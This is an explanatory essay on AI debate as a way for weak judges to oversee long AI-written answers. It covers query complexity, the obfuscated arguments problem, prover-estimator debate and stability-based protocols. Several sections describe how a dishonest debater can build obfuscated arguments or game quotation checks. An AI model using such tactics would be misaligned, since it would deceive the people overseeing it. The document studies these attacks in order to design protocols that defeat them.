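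4. The debate continues with one challenged objection, and the next round is only about whether that objection is sound.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a fixed limit on rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrated cross-examination with a dispute about primes "between 5 and 10", which is the last round of a debate under these rules. The debate starts with a claim that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It narrows to the numbers up to 10, and then to those between 5 and 10, which are few enough for the judge to list.

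The character limits give a rough estimate of how long a judge would take to read a debate about a hundred-page report. A round has at most 1,000 characters, excluding quotations from cross-examination. If each argument had only two supporting claims, the debaters would need eleven rounds to get from 2,048 statements to one, and the whole record would be about 1,800 words. With four claims per argument, they would need six rounds and about 1,000 words. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, and either record would roughly fit in that time. But the estimate assumes that 250 characters are enough to state what 25 pages establish, and limits of this kind caused the ambiguity that Barnes and colleagues ran into.

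### Spending a reveal

So far the debaters have only talked about the report. At some point one of them may have to show the judge part of it, but a game that Irving and colleagues designed suggests that this need not happen often. In this game, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge doesn't see. The players can say anything and can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may reveal only one pixel during the debate.

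Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the picture shows a dog, can't admit this, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around the same spot. Bob has to lie again to explain that, and eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which Alice reveals to win the debate.

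One pixel is enough because a player who leaves a claim unchallenged in effect admits that it is true. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal the pixel and win at once. The judge can therefore believe a whole series of unchallenged claims about the picture without seeing any of it. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie when the players were skilled, but they left a proper experiment to others. They also proposed a version in which the players could reveal only one word of a Wikipedia page.

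In the running example, the challenger might say that the report gives a particular pace for bond sales on page 64. If the answerer accepts that, the challenger doesn't need to reveal anything. If the answerer denies it, the challenger reveals the statement and proves it authentic, with a hash tree if necessary, which shows the judge that the answerer lied.

A passage shows the judge only what the report says, unlike a pixel, which settles the argument about the photograph. To decide whether central banks really sold bonds at that pace, the judge needs outside evidence, such as the banks' published holdings. The debaters can narrow that evidence in the same way, down to one line of one table. But the evidence has to exist in a form that neither debater can fake, and a hundred-page policy report will contain some forecasts and causal claims for which no such table exists.

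Treating silence as an admission also assumes a competent opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about short stories they hadn't read. Human debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn. When judges got the answer wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of cases and had not responded to the opponent in 21%. A judge who took each silence as an admission would have believed some false claims.

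The same experiments support the idea that a judge can decide after seeing very little. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or a little under 1,000 characters, and judges were right 84% of the time. When a judge heard from only one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, the expert revealed more of the story (5.8%) and the judge was right less often (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent could have refuted it and didn't, so debaters need fewer quotations to back it up. However, the stories were about a tenth as long as the hundred-page report and, like the photograph, they were the final authority on every question, which a report is not.

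The judge also has to know that a quotation is real. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a simple check. Debaters mark their quotations, a program searches the story for the same text, and the judge sees each quotation labelled as verified or unverified. The program strips punctuation and ignores capitalization when it compares the text. That is harmless in fiction, but if the program simply deletes the punctuation, a debater could quote "1.5%" from an economic report as "15%" and the quotation would still be labelled as verified. A debater could also leave out the word "not" by starting a quotation just after it. Revealing only whole statements, character for character, would prevent both tricks.

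### Debate query complexity

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little a judge could read in principle. They treat a question as a function $f$ that takes $n$ bits and returns 0 or 1. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, and they take turns writing bits. The judge then reads some bits of the input and of the debate, and can use the bits already read to choose the next one. The *debate query complexity* of $f$, written $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$, is the smallest $\ell$ for which some set of rules lets the honest debater always win, whatever the opponent does, when the judge reads at most $\ell$ bits. The length of the debate doesn't count toward $\ell$.

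Suppose a circuit of $s$ gates computes $f$, where each gate takes two bits and returns one, for example by returning 1 only if both are 1. Then

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le \log_2 s+3.$$

The proof uses the same move as the debate about the long proof:

1. Alice, who argues for 0, writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts this or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice wrote 1 for the last gate, he names that one.
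3. The judge reads the name, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which takes 3 bits, and checks them against the gate's rule.

If the right answer is 1, Alice can't write 0 at the end without getting at least one gate wrong, so Bob can always name a wrong gate. If the right answer is 0 and Alice has been honest, every gate is correct and Bob's objection fails. For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, about a million, the judge reads 23 bits.

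Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the trick to the judge. In an ordinary debate the judge reads everything and does some work to reach a verdict. They have Alice write out that work as well, gate by gate, and Bob name a step in it that is wrong. If the judge's work takes a polynomial number of gates, the logarithm of that number grows only in proportion to $\log n$. This gives the main theorem,

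$$\mathrm{PSPACE/poly}=\{f:\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)\}.$$

The class on the left contains every problem that polynomial-length debates can decide with a polynomial-time judge who may also consult a fixed table of advice for each input length. So anything that efficient debate can decide, it can decide with a judge who reads a logarithmic number of bits. Conversely, a judge who makes only $\ell$ reads can depend on at most $2^{\ell}$ different positions, so few that we can shorten the debate and write the judge down as a table.

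The same counting argument gives a lower limit. If each of the $n$ input bits can matter, the judge needs at least $\log_2 n$ reads, because with fewer, some bit would never affect the verdict. Letting the judge choose bits at random and be wrong a third of the time saves at most about three reads. For an input of a million bits, the lower limit is around 20 reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that this is enough however complex the problem, but their proof gives about 63 for a circuit with $n^3$ gates. That figure rises with the exponent but remains tiny next to a million.

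The theorem shows that a very short check can, in principle, be enough to judge a very long answer. It is a much weaker guide to how long a person would need, because the model leaves out most of what makes judging a report hard. Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, so Alice can evaluate every gate and Bob never overlooks an error. Everyone knows the circuit, and the judge applies each gate's exact rule without mistakes, but no one has a circuit for whether a report gives good advice. The model also counts bits, but a person can't judge a report one bit at a time. For statement 1,300, the equivalent of the last step is to read and understand the statement and whatever it directly depends on, perhaps sixty words out of 40,000.

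Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several of these gaps as open problems, including debaters with limited computing power, judges that are opaque models, and questions that depend on human values. They also ask whether debates between real language models show the logarithmic pattern.

### How much context the judge needs

Unlike a gate in a circuit, a sentence may change meaning when it is read outside its report. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a distribution agreement that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether that clause covers a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly when it saw only the clause and correctly when it also saw the definition.

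Wu and Xiao ran the same comparison on questions about invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 18.2% of the questions wrong overall, with error rates of 4.2% for words used in their normal sense and 36.5% for common words with a special local meaning. Invented words caused fewer errors (12.7%) than redefined common words, presumably because a familiar word gives no sign that a definition is missing. Asking again didn't help much. When another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, made an error, it repeated the wrong answer in all ten further attempts 41% of the time. Its stated confidence didn't indicate which of its answers about redefined words were wrong.

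An honest answerer could lose because the judge hasn't seen a definition. Suppose page 5 of the report says that the bonds a central bank has "shed" include those that matured, which makes the sentence on page 64 true. A dishonest challenger could reveal only page 64, and the judge would probably rule against the answerer without noticing that a definition was missing. The rules should therefore let the answerer reveal page 5 in reply, rather than rely on the judge to ask for more context. The answerer has a strong incentive to reveal it, and a definition is usually short. This is only a partial remedy. In Wu and Xiao's tests, definitions fixed most errors on the invented vocabularies but only about half of those on real contracts, and the tests used models, not people.

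Short excerpts can be enough if they are the right ones. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a language model acting as judge caught 92.7% of the problems it was looking for when it had the whole source and 90.8% when it had only the relevant sentences. A debate has no neutral party to pick those sentences, but the two debaters have opposite interests in what the judge sees, so their selections together should cover most of what matters.

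The judge may also need the earlier rounds of the debate. Irving and colleagues note that the PSPACE result still holds if the judge sees only a few consecutive statements at a time, but they suspect people would do worse under this restriction. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to focus on the last round but gave them the whole record, because the last claim often made no sense without it.

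### Who chooses the passage

The challenger chooses where to look in halving, in the first-flaw rule and in the query-complexity proof, because an answerer given the choice would steer the judge towards its best pages. In their experiments, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater pick which contested objection to pursue, since they had no settled rule for the choice and wanted to test the worst case. That wouldn't work as a rule for training, where nobody knows in advance which debater is dishonest. When a challenger is sure that something is wrong but can't tell where, Li and colleagues have it draw the next claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the claims combine.

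Whoever chooses the passage, the judge has to check it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case from their experiments with programming problems. A program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number $s$. It rejected only requests where $s$ was less than $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. The judge, a weaker model, accepted the program when judging alone. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again, tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, found that the sum can't be less than 5, and rejected the program.

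In the other case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge had the right passage, but it wrote out a table of checks with a special case for 0 that didn't exist in the code, dismissed the objection, and reached the wrong verdict.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with five pairs of models. It improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge nearly always checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the share of correct verdicts that involved real checking fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one, as though the judge had simply taken the critic's word. Later rebuttals added almost nothing, which suggests that one well-chosen objection provides most of the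 benefit. That is encouraging for long answers, but the judges in this study could see the whole answer, and the tasks were programs and puzzles, where a judge can check an objection by working through an example.

The remaining option is to let the judge choose what to check. A small experiment in 2026 tried this with 106 questions about three invented worlds, each described on about a page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model released in 2024, could see the description and debated each question, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge was either the same model or a smaller one with 8 billion parameters, and saw only the debate. It could pick factual claims from the debate and ask another copy of the 70B model, which had the description, whether the description supported them.

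| Fact-check queries allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few fact-checks than with none. Two patterns accounted for most of the debates that a judge got right without fact-checks but wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker wrongly rejected the claim. For example, the judge asked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the fact-checker replied "no" when it should have said that the text didn't address the point. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, it asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater,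 received a "yes", and took this as a reason to believe that debater's answer.

The experiment is too small and artificial to settle much. Each percentage in the first four rows comes from 318 debates, so the larger judge's errors clearly rose, from 6 to 30. The last row comes from only 39 debates, and a true error rate of up to about 7% could easily produce no errors in that many. Both models are weak by current standards, and a better fact-checker would remove many of the larger judge's mistakes. The judge would probably have avoided its mistake about the penalty if it had seen the exact sentence instead of only a yes or no.

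The smaller judge's mistake is more worrying for long answers because it can happen even when the fact-checker is accurate. A dishonest answerer with a hundred-page report has more than two thousand true statements to offer for checking. If the judge confirms some of them, the report will look reliable despite the false one on page 64. It would help if an opponent could reply that a confirmed statement is irrelevant, but in this experiment the judge made its queries after the debate, when neither debater could respond.

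## When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

To halve a dispute or point at a false statement, the challenger has to know where the error is. Sometimes it will know only that there is one. In the running example, it might have learned enough about bond markets to be sure that selling at the recommended pace would cause a crisis. It can then conclude that something in the report is false without knowing which of the 2,048 statements it is. If it attacks one at random, it will almost certainly pick a true one, and the judge will rule for the answerer.

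Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An obfuscated argument is a long, false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people and changing the rules to stop one dishonest tactic after another. Barnes and Christiano had no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

### The factoring example

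Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a particular number with 617 digits, has any smaller prime factors. It does. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is so much harder that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty. The honest debater reports the result of a primality test and proves that the test works. The liar picks some number $X$ and makes two claims:

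1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than $X$.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If it could always tell which, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range. When the liar splits each range into smaller ones, nearly all of the smaller ranges contain no factor, so an honest debater who guesses will nearly always end up disputing a true claim.

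The dishonest debater can also make the honest debater's complaint, saying that some step in the primality proof must be wrong although it can't tell which. The judge then has two complicated arguments, and each debater insists that the other's has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that a flaw in the primality proof would be easy to find, while failing to find a factor of a 617-digit number means very little. They were more worried by their work on physics puzzles. They could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying, and saw no easy way to find the flaws except by inspecting every claim.

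The honest arguments were hard to tell apart from the dishonest ones because they were also long and depended on many claims at once. One honest argument already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. In the debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim, one gave it a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. To rule for the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. They had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so a better challenger might have found them.

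### How to build one

To defend a wrong answer, the dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that supports it. The claim would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and keeps going until it is either defending something true or has collected so many convenient false claims that it can support almost anything.

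Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic where one can count the flaws. Suppose $F$ is false and the liar wants to prove it. It chooses a statement $A$ that has an even chance of being true and asserts

$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A\Rightarrow F.$$

Together these imply $F$, so they can't both be true. If $A$ is true, the second is false. If $A$ is false, the first is false, and the second is true because an implication with a false premise counts as true. The liar can then choose another even-chance statement $B$ and replace $A$ by the pair

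$$B\Rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B\Rightarrow A)\Rightarrow A,$$

and do the same for the other half with a third statement. That gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, each with probability 1/4. After eleven rounds there are 2,048 claims, as many as in the report on quantitative easing, and still only one is false.

The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning an earlier copy of it doesn't help. Cross-examination exposes a debater that changes its story, but this one can give the same answer every time.

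### Why long answers invite it

A hundred-page report contains only the top layer of its argument. The sentence on page 64 depends on central banks' accounts, price data, and a view of what counts as a disruption. If each of the 2,048 statements needed twenty further claims to justify it, and each of those needed twenty more, the bottom layer would hold about 819,000 claims. The author also decides how to split up the argument, and a policy report with many parts wouldn't look suspicious.

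The honest debater may have good reason to think an argument is wrong but be unable to say which step fails. For example, an expert can be confident that a plan will fail because similar plans have failed. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are justified in being 90% confident in a view far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated, but its reasons for thinking so may also come from experience, such as a feeling that an approach to a physics problem will get messy.

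This problem does not arise in the early theorems about debate, which assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, though nobody expected real systems to have it. Such a debater can factor RSA-2048 or inspect all 819,000 claims, so it can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a capable model's concepts would lead it to the right branch of an enormous argument without a search, but they came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, one can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a checker using randomness can verify in polynomial time.

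Irving and others had already pointed out that good play in a debate might require an infeasible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could deliberately create this situation in plain language, on ordinary questions.

### Writing out the whole argument

One proposal is for each debater to write out its full argument in advance, so that the opponent can read it and quote the weak passage. This works if the argument is short enough to write down. In the formal version, doubly-efficient debate (from Brown-Cohen and colleagues), the challenger names a step in a fully written argument and the judge checks only that step.

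The important change from the older theorems is how little computation the honest debater needs. If an AI system needs $T$ steps to solve a problem when it doesn't have to convince anyone, an honest debater needs only about $T\log T$ steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because the liar has to write everything out. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors, it would have to write an entry for each candidate, which means more than $10^{300}$ entries, while the honest proof fits in a document.

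Brown-Cohen and colleagues open with the example of a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars and somebody has to be certain of every passage. With their method, a person would read only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

The answerer still has to write all 819,000 claims under the report, and the challenger has to read them. At about twenty words each, they would come to 16 million words. AI systems can do that, although doing it for every training example would be expensive. More fundamentally, the method requires a written argument of feasible length, in steps that a person could judge with enough patience. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very capable systems may reach some conclusions for which no such argument exists, and the method can't help judge those.

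Debate has a further limitation when people disagree about the individual steps. In another example from the paper, an AI system reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out one study because it estimates that three quarters of people would say the study has a clear methodological flaw. If the challenger disputes this, the judge polls people and compares the result with the estimate. Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires a limit on their combined effect. If the probability of agreement on every question shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final result must shift by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgments needed grows with $K^2$. An average over many people has a small $K$. A conclusion that needs all 2,048 statements to be true has a $K$ of about 2,048, and asking people about every statement would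 then take less effort.

"A constant number of human judgments" sounds more practical than it is so far, because the constant is large even for small $K$. With $K=1$, the rules as written would have the judge collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. The proof was presumably meant to show that some constant exists, and an experiment would use a much smaller one.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

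Prover-estimator debate avoids the full written argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask the challenger to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part is to be true. A round goes as follows:

1. The answerer splits the claim under dispute into smaller claims.
2. The challenger states how probable it is that each is true. Formally, it gives a probability for every combination of true and false.
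3. The answerer picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the challenger's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The next round is about that claim. In the last round, a person judges it.

The answerer earns points in proportion to the size of the error it identifies, provided it got the direction right, and the challenger loses the same number. In the last round, the person's verdict determines the error. In earlier rounds, the error is the difference between the challenger's probability for a claim and the probability implied by its probabilities for the claim's parts. Rewards get larger with each round, so that a debater can't gain more by bluffing early than it loses when the bluff is exposed.

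Suppose the answerer has written a report in which exactly one of 2,048 statements is false, and neither debater knows which. The challenger declares that the report as a whole is wrong and that each statement has a 2,047/2,048 probability of being true. These claims are consistent, because they describe a report with one false statement in an unknown place. The answerer must now find an error in them. The best it can do is pick a statement, say that its probability is slightly too low, and earn 1/2,048 of a point if the statement turns out to be true. The answerer's ignorance of its own flaw no longer protects it, because it would have to know more than the challenger to score.

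The guarantee has two halves. Let $d$ be the number of rounds and $\rho$ a measure of how fragile the argument may be. An honest answerer can secure an expected score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions. And whatever strategy an answerer uses, some challenger with a comparable amount of computing power can hold its average score to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

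where $\eta$ can be as small as one likes if the challenger may compute for longer. An answerer who wants the highest average score therefore has to be right almost all the time.

A dishonest challenger can also use the same numbers against a true report. It declares the report wrong and gives each of the 2,048 true statements a probability of 2,047/2,048, which is off by only 1/2,048. The honest answerer can then point only to tiny errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem by requiring a *stable* decomposition, one in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part differs from the truth with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion can change with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For a conclusion that needs all 2,048 statements, $\rho$ is 2,048.

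An honest answerer with only a fragile argument will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as erring on the side of safety, since the method can't tell true fragile arguments from false ones. They also think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgments. In a comment on the protocol's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the formal work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. Barnes argued that it was always possible to be safe by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, and that the 2020 work had asked for a way to accept the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes seems right about what the theorem leaves open, although a proof that liars can't profit from obfuscation is still worth having.

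The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. It holds on average over questions, so the judge may still get any particular question wrong. The challenger's winning strategy depends on the answerer's strategy, which has to be fixed first. The proof also builds the winning strategy with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good challenger of moderate size exists, but training would still have to find one. Even a moderate size can require a lot of computation, because the amount contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of smaller claims per round. For ten claims, this factor is about ten billion.

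The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the definition of stability used each claim's probability given the others instead of its probability by itself. Li, Xun and Chen found and corrected the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as authors. They and Brown-Cohen have also published a different protocol for the same class of problems.

### Objecting to a fragile argument

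In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the answerer splits a claim into parts and says which of them are true. The challenger can then show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, in which case the answerer loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger draws one part at random, and the debate continues with that part. At the last step, a person judges a single claim.

Their example is a dispute about whether a statistical assumption is justified, which everybody agrees to settle by the majority of published papers. Suppose there are 99 papers and the answerer says that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If there is really no majority, at most 49 do, so the answerer is lying about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who has read none of the papers can therefore pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a lie.

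If the answerer says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie is enough to create a false majority. A challenger who checks one of the 50 at random has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie, and would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it.

| Papers said to support the claim, of 99 | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random pick finds a lie | Sensitivity |
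|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

In this example, sensitivity is simply one divided by the chance of finding a lie. The general definition, which complexity theorists call *fractional block sensitivity*, also covers arguments whose parts don't all matter equally. Give each part $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$, so that every set of parts whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights:

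$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every overturning set } B.$$

The challenger picks part $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If the conclusion is false, the parts the answerer lied about form an overturning set, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their total weight is therefore at least 1, and the challenger picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. This measure is exactly the stability that prover-estimator debate requires.

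A lie survives into the next round with a probability of at least $1/\rho$, so after $d$ rounds the challenger has exposed it with a probability of at least $\rho^{-d}$. Suppose an argument has three levels and each claim in it depends on 99 smaller ones. Checking the whole argument would mean checking $99^3=970{,}299$ claims at the lowest level. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at every level, a single debate exposes the lie with a probability of at least $1/4^3$, or 1 in 64, and about 190 debates expose it with 95% probability. If each claim instead required a majority of its smaller claims to be true, 50 out of 99, the chance in a single debate would be 1 in 125,000, and it would take about 370,000 debates to reach 95%.

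Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, the new one holds in the worst case, for every question. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other side does. An honest answerer with a stable decomposition wins every debate, and an honest challenger who follows the rules exposes any liar after enough repetitions. The exponential factor also disappears. With 99 claims per round, prover-estimator debate would involve a factor of $2^{297}$, whereas here the challenger only has to work out the weights and draw a number.

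The theory treats the person's verdict at the end of each debate as correct by definition. Even rare mistakes matter, though, because an honest answerer has to win all 190 debates. If a person wrongly rejects a true claim 1% of the time, the chance of losing at least one debate is $1-0.99^{190}$, or about 85%. Having several people recheck any claim that made the answerer lose a debate would remove most of these errors, unless the people share the same misconception.

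Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better as long as it treats human judgment as a black box. They make things as easy as possible for the checker by showing it the whole tree of claims and combining the judge with an honest challenger. They then compare a world where the conclusion is true with one where it is false, which differ only in the answers to a few questions that the checker is unlikely to ask. Until it happens to ask one of them, both worlds look identical. If every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, a checker who is wrong at most a fraction $\delta$ of the time needs at least

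$$(1-2\delta)\,\rho^{d}$$

judgments. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 5% errors, the minimum is 58, against the 190 or so that the protocol uses. The count includes the challenger's own predictions of what a person would say, so a well-informed challenger can't get below it by doing the searching in private. It could, however, presumably bring only the false claim to a real person once it has found it.

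To get past this limit, a protocol would have to use something about human judgment other than the answers people give. Classical interactive proofs do this for computer programs by working with the code, but human judgment has no code that anyone can read. Li and colleagues suggest another possibility, using the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the answerer, which their own protocol does not use.

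### Doing without an opponent

A challenger who only calculates weights and draws random numbers hardly needs to be an AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove it altogether. They object that debate relies on two systems of equal ability, at least one of which has an incentive to be truthful, and that this may not hold in practice. Their alternative has a single AI system prove its result to a verifier:

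1. The system carries out the task and lists every question that it would have put to a person, with the answers it expects. It commits to the list with a hash tree.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the task, carried out with those answers, leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier opens a few random entries in the list and asks people whether the answers are right.

The proof in the second step shows that the result follows from the listed answers, and the random checks show that most of those answers are right. Together they guarantee a correct result only if the task is *robust*, meaning that a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers never changes the outcome. The number of checks is then proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Guan and colleagues' rewinding method also requires robustness.

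Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every task that consults a black box. If the outcome depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues argue that tasks involving human judgment ought to be robust because people make mistakes, and that one could make more tasks robust by asking several people or rephrasing the question. They leave open which realistic tasks meet the condition.

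They also give a method that needs only one query when a low-degree polynomial describes the black box. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a single random point will almost certainly reveal a wrong one. A database can be put into this form, but nobody can ask a person for the value of a polynomial at a random point.

The random checks are a little less efficient than Li and colleagues' weights because they treat all answers alike. In the example with 66 of 99 papers, a verifier who samples from all 99 has a 17% chance of finding one of the 17 lies with each check, and needs 16 checks to find one with 95% probability. A challenger who samples only from the 66 needs 11. The single-prover method also requires an exact description of the whole task, which is a larger disadvantage for reports. Nobody has such a description for "assess the effectiveness of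 quantitative easing", and Chen and colleagues leave such tasks to future work. In a debate, the answerer can decide how to split up the task as it goes along, as long as everybody accepts the rule for combining the parts.

The rule of going by the majority of papers deserves more suspicion than it gets in the theory. If all 66 papers correctly report what they found but rely on the same faulty data set, checking one at random may turn up nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the rule itself. A challenger who understands the subject could object to the rule, which is one reason to keep a real opponent even where picking papers at random would satisfy the theorem.

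### When the advice depends on one sentence

One false sentence is enough to make the report on quantitative easing dangerous. How hard it is for these methods to catch that sentence depends on whether anybody can see which sentences the advice relies on. If the report shows that its recommendation to sell quickly relies only on page 64, the recommendation's sensitivity is 1, the lowest possible value, and the challenger goes straight to that page. The sensitivity is 2,048 only if the recommendation needs every statement in the report. Random checks would then have to cover 1,946 statements to have a 95% chance of including the false one.

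An answerer can therefore make its report much easier to check by saying what its advice depends on. Suppose it names four claims that must all be true, and the only false one is that central banks have sold bonds at this pace without disruption. To support that claim, it says that six of the nine past episodes went smoothly, and everybody accepts that a majority is enough. Because the claim is false, at most four of the nine went smoothly, so the answerer is lying about at least two of the six. A challenger that knows nothing about central banks can pick at random. It has a 1/4 chance of picking the false claim, and then at least a 1/3 chance of picking one of the lies. This gives it at least a 1/12 chance of finding a lie in each debate, and at least a 95% chance of finding one after about 35 debates.

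An honest answerer can't always build redundancy into an answer. The precise wording of a contract has none, and neither does a long calculation. For calculations and proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters supply a version that a computer can check and debate only the less exact claims. For a contract, the remaining option is to write everything out and have the challenger read all of it.

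The report's 2,048 statements are already written down, so the challenger can examine every one and has no reason to leave the search to chance. Stability matters for the much larger argument that supports the report, which nobody has written down. If page 64 cites a single unpublished estimate, and neither debater can tell whether it is right, none of these protocols will settle the question. A judge who has to choose should treat the estimate as unsupported, even though this will sometimes mean rejecting a true report.

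## Deciding between two long answers

By the end of a narrowed dispute, the judge can usually tell whether one statement is true, but this doesn't decide who wins. The challenger may have proved that a statement on page 64 of the report on quantitative easing is false, but its own hundred-page report probably contains mistakes too. How much a proven mistake counts depends on the question the judge has to answer.

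### Three instructions for the judge

Irving and colleagues (2018) instruct the judge to reward the debater who said the most useful true thing, so the judge has to weigh usefulness against truth. Suppose the challenger points out that the report has the wrong year for a bond sale, and the answerer replies that the year makes no difference to the advice. If both are right, the judge has to decide which statement is more useful.

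Barnes and colleagues gave their judges a narrower question. One debater defends a claim, the other attaches an objection to it, and the judge decides whether the claim with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. They also told judges to assume that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make only true claims. A judge who accepts this can believe anything both debaters agree on, and can rule against a debater as soon as there is compelling evidence that it lied or misled, which is much easier than weighing two entire cases.

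The assumption that one debater is honest will often be false, since both may lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy, provided that an honest debater beats every dishonest one. They were less sure about training, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a debater no credit for lying a little less.

Under a 2020 revision of these rules, the judge decides which of two answers is *better* rather than whether an answer is true, because whether a claim is true can depend on definitions. A reader of Barnes and colleagues' write-up gave the example of whether viruses are alive, which has no right answer until somebody defines "alive". The reader added that clarifying a definition doesn't help someone choose between two actions. Asking which answer is better suits policy reports, because a judge can compare two recommendations without settling every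 definition in them.

The drawback of choosing the better report is that one wins even if both recommend selling bonds too fast. A central bank about to act on the winning report also needs to know whether it is good enough.

### What a rival answer adds

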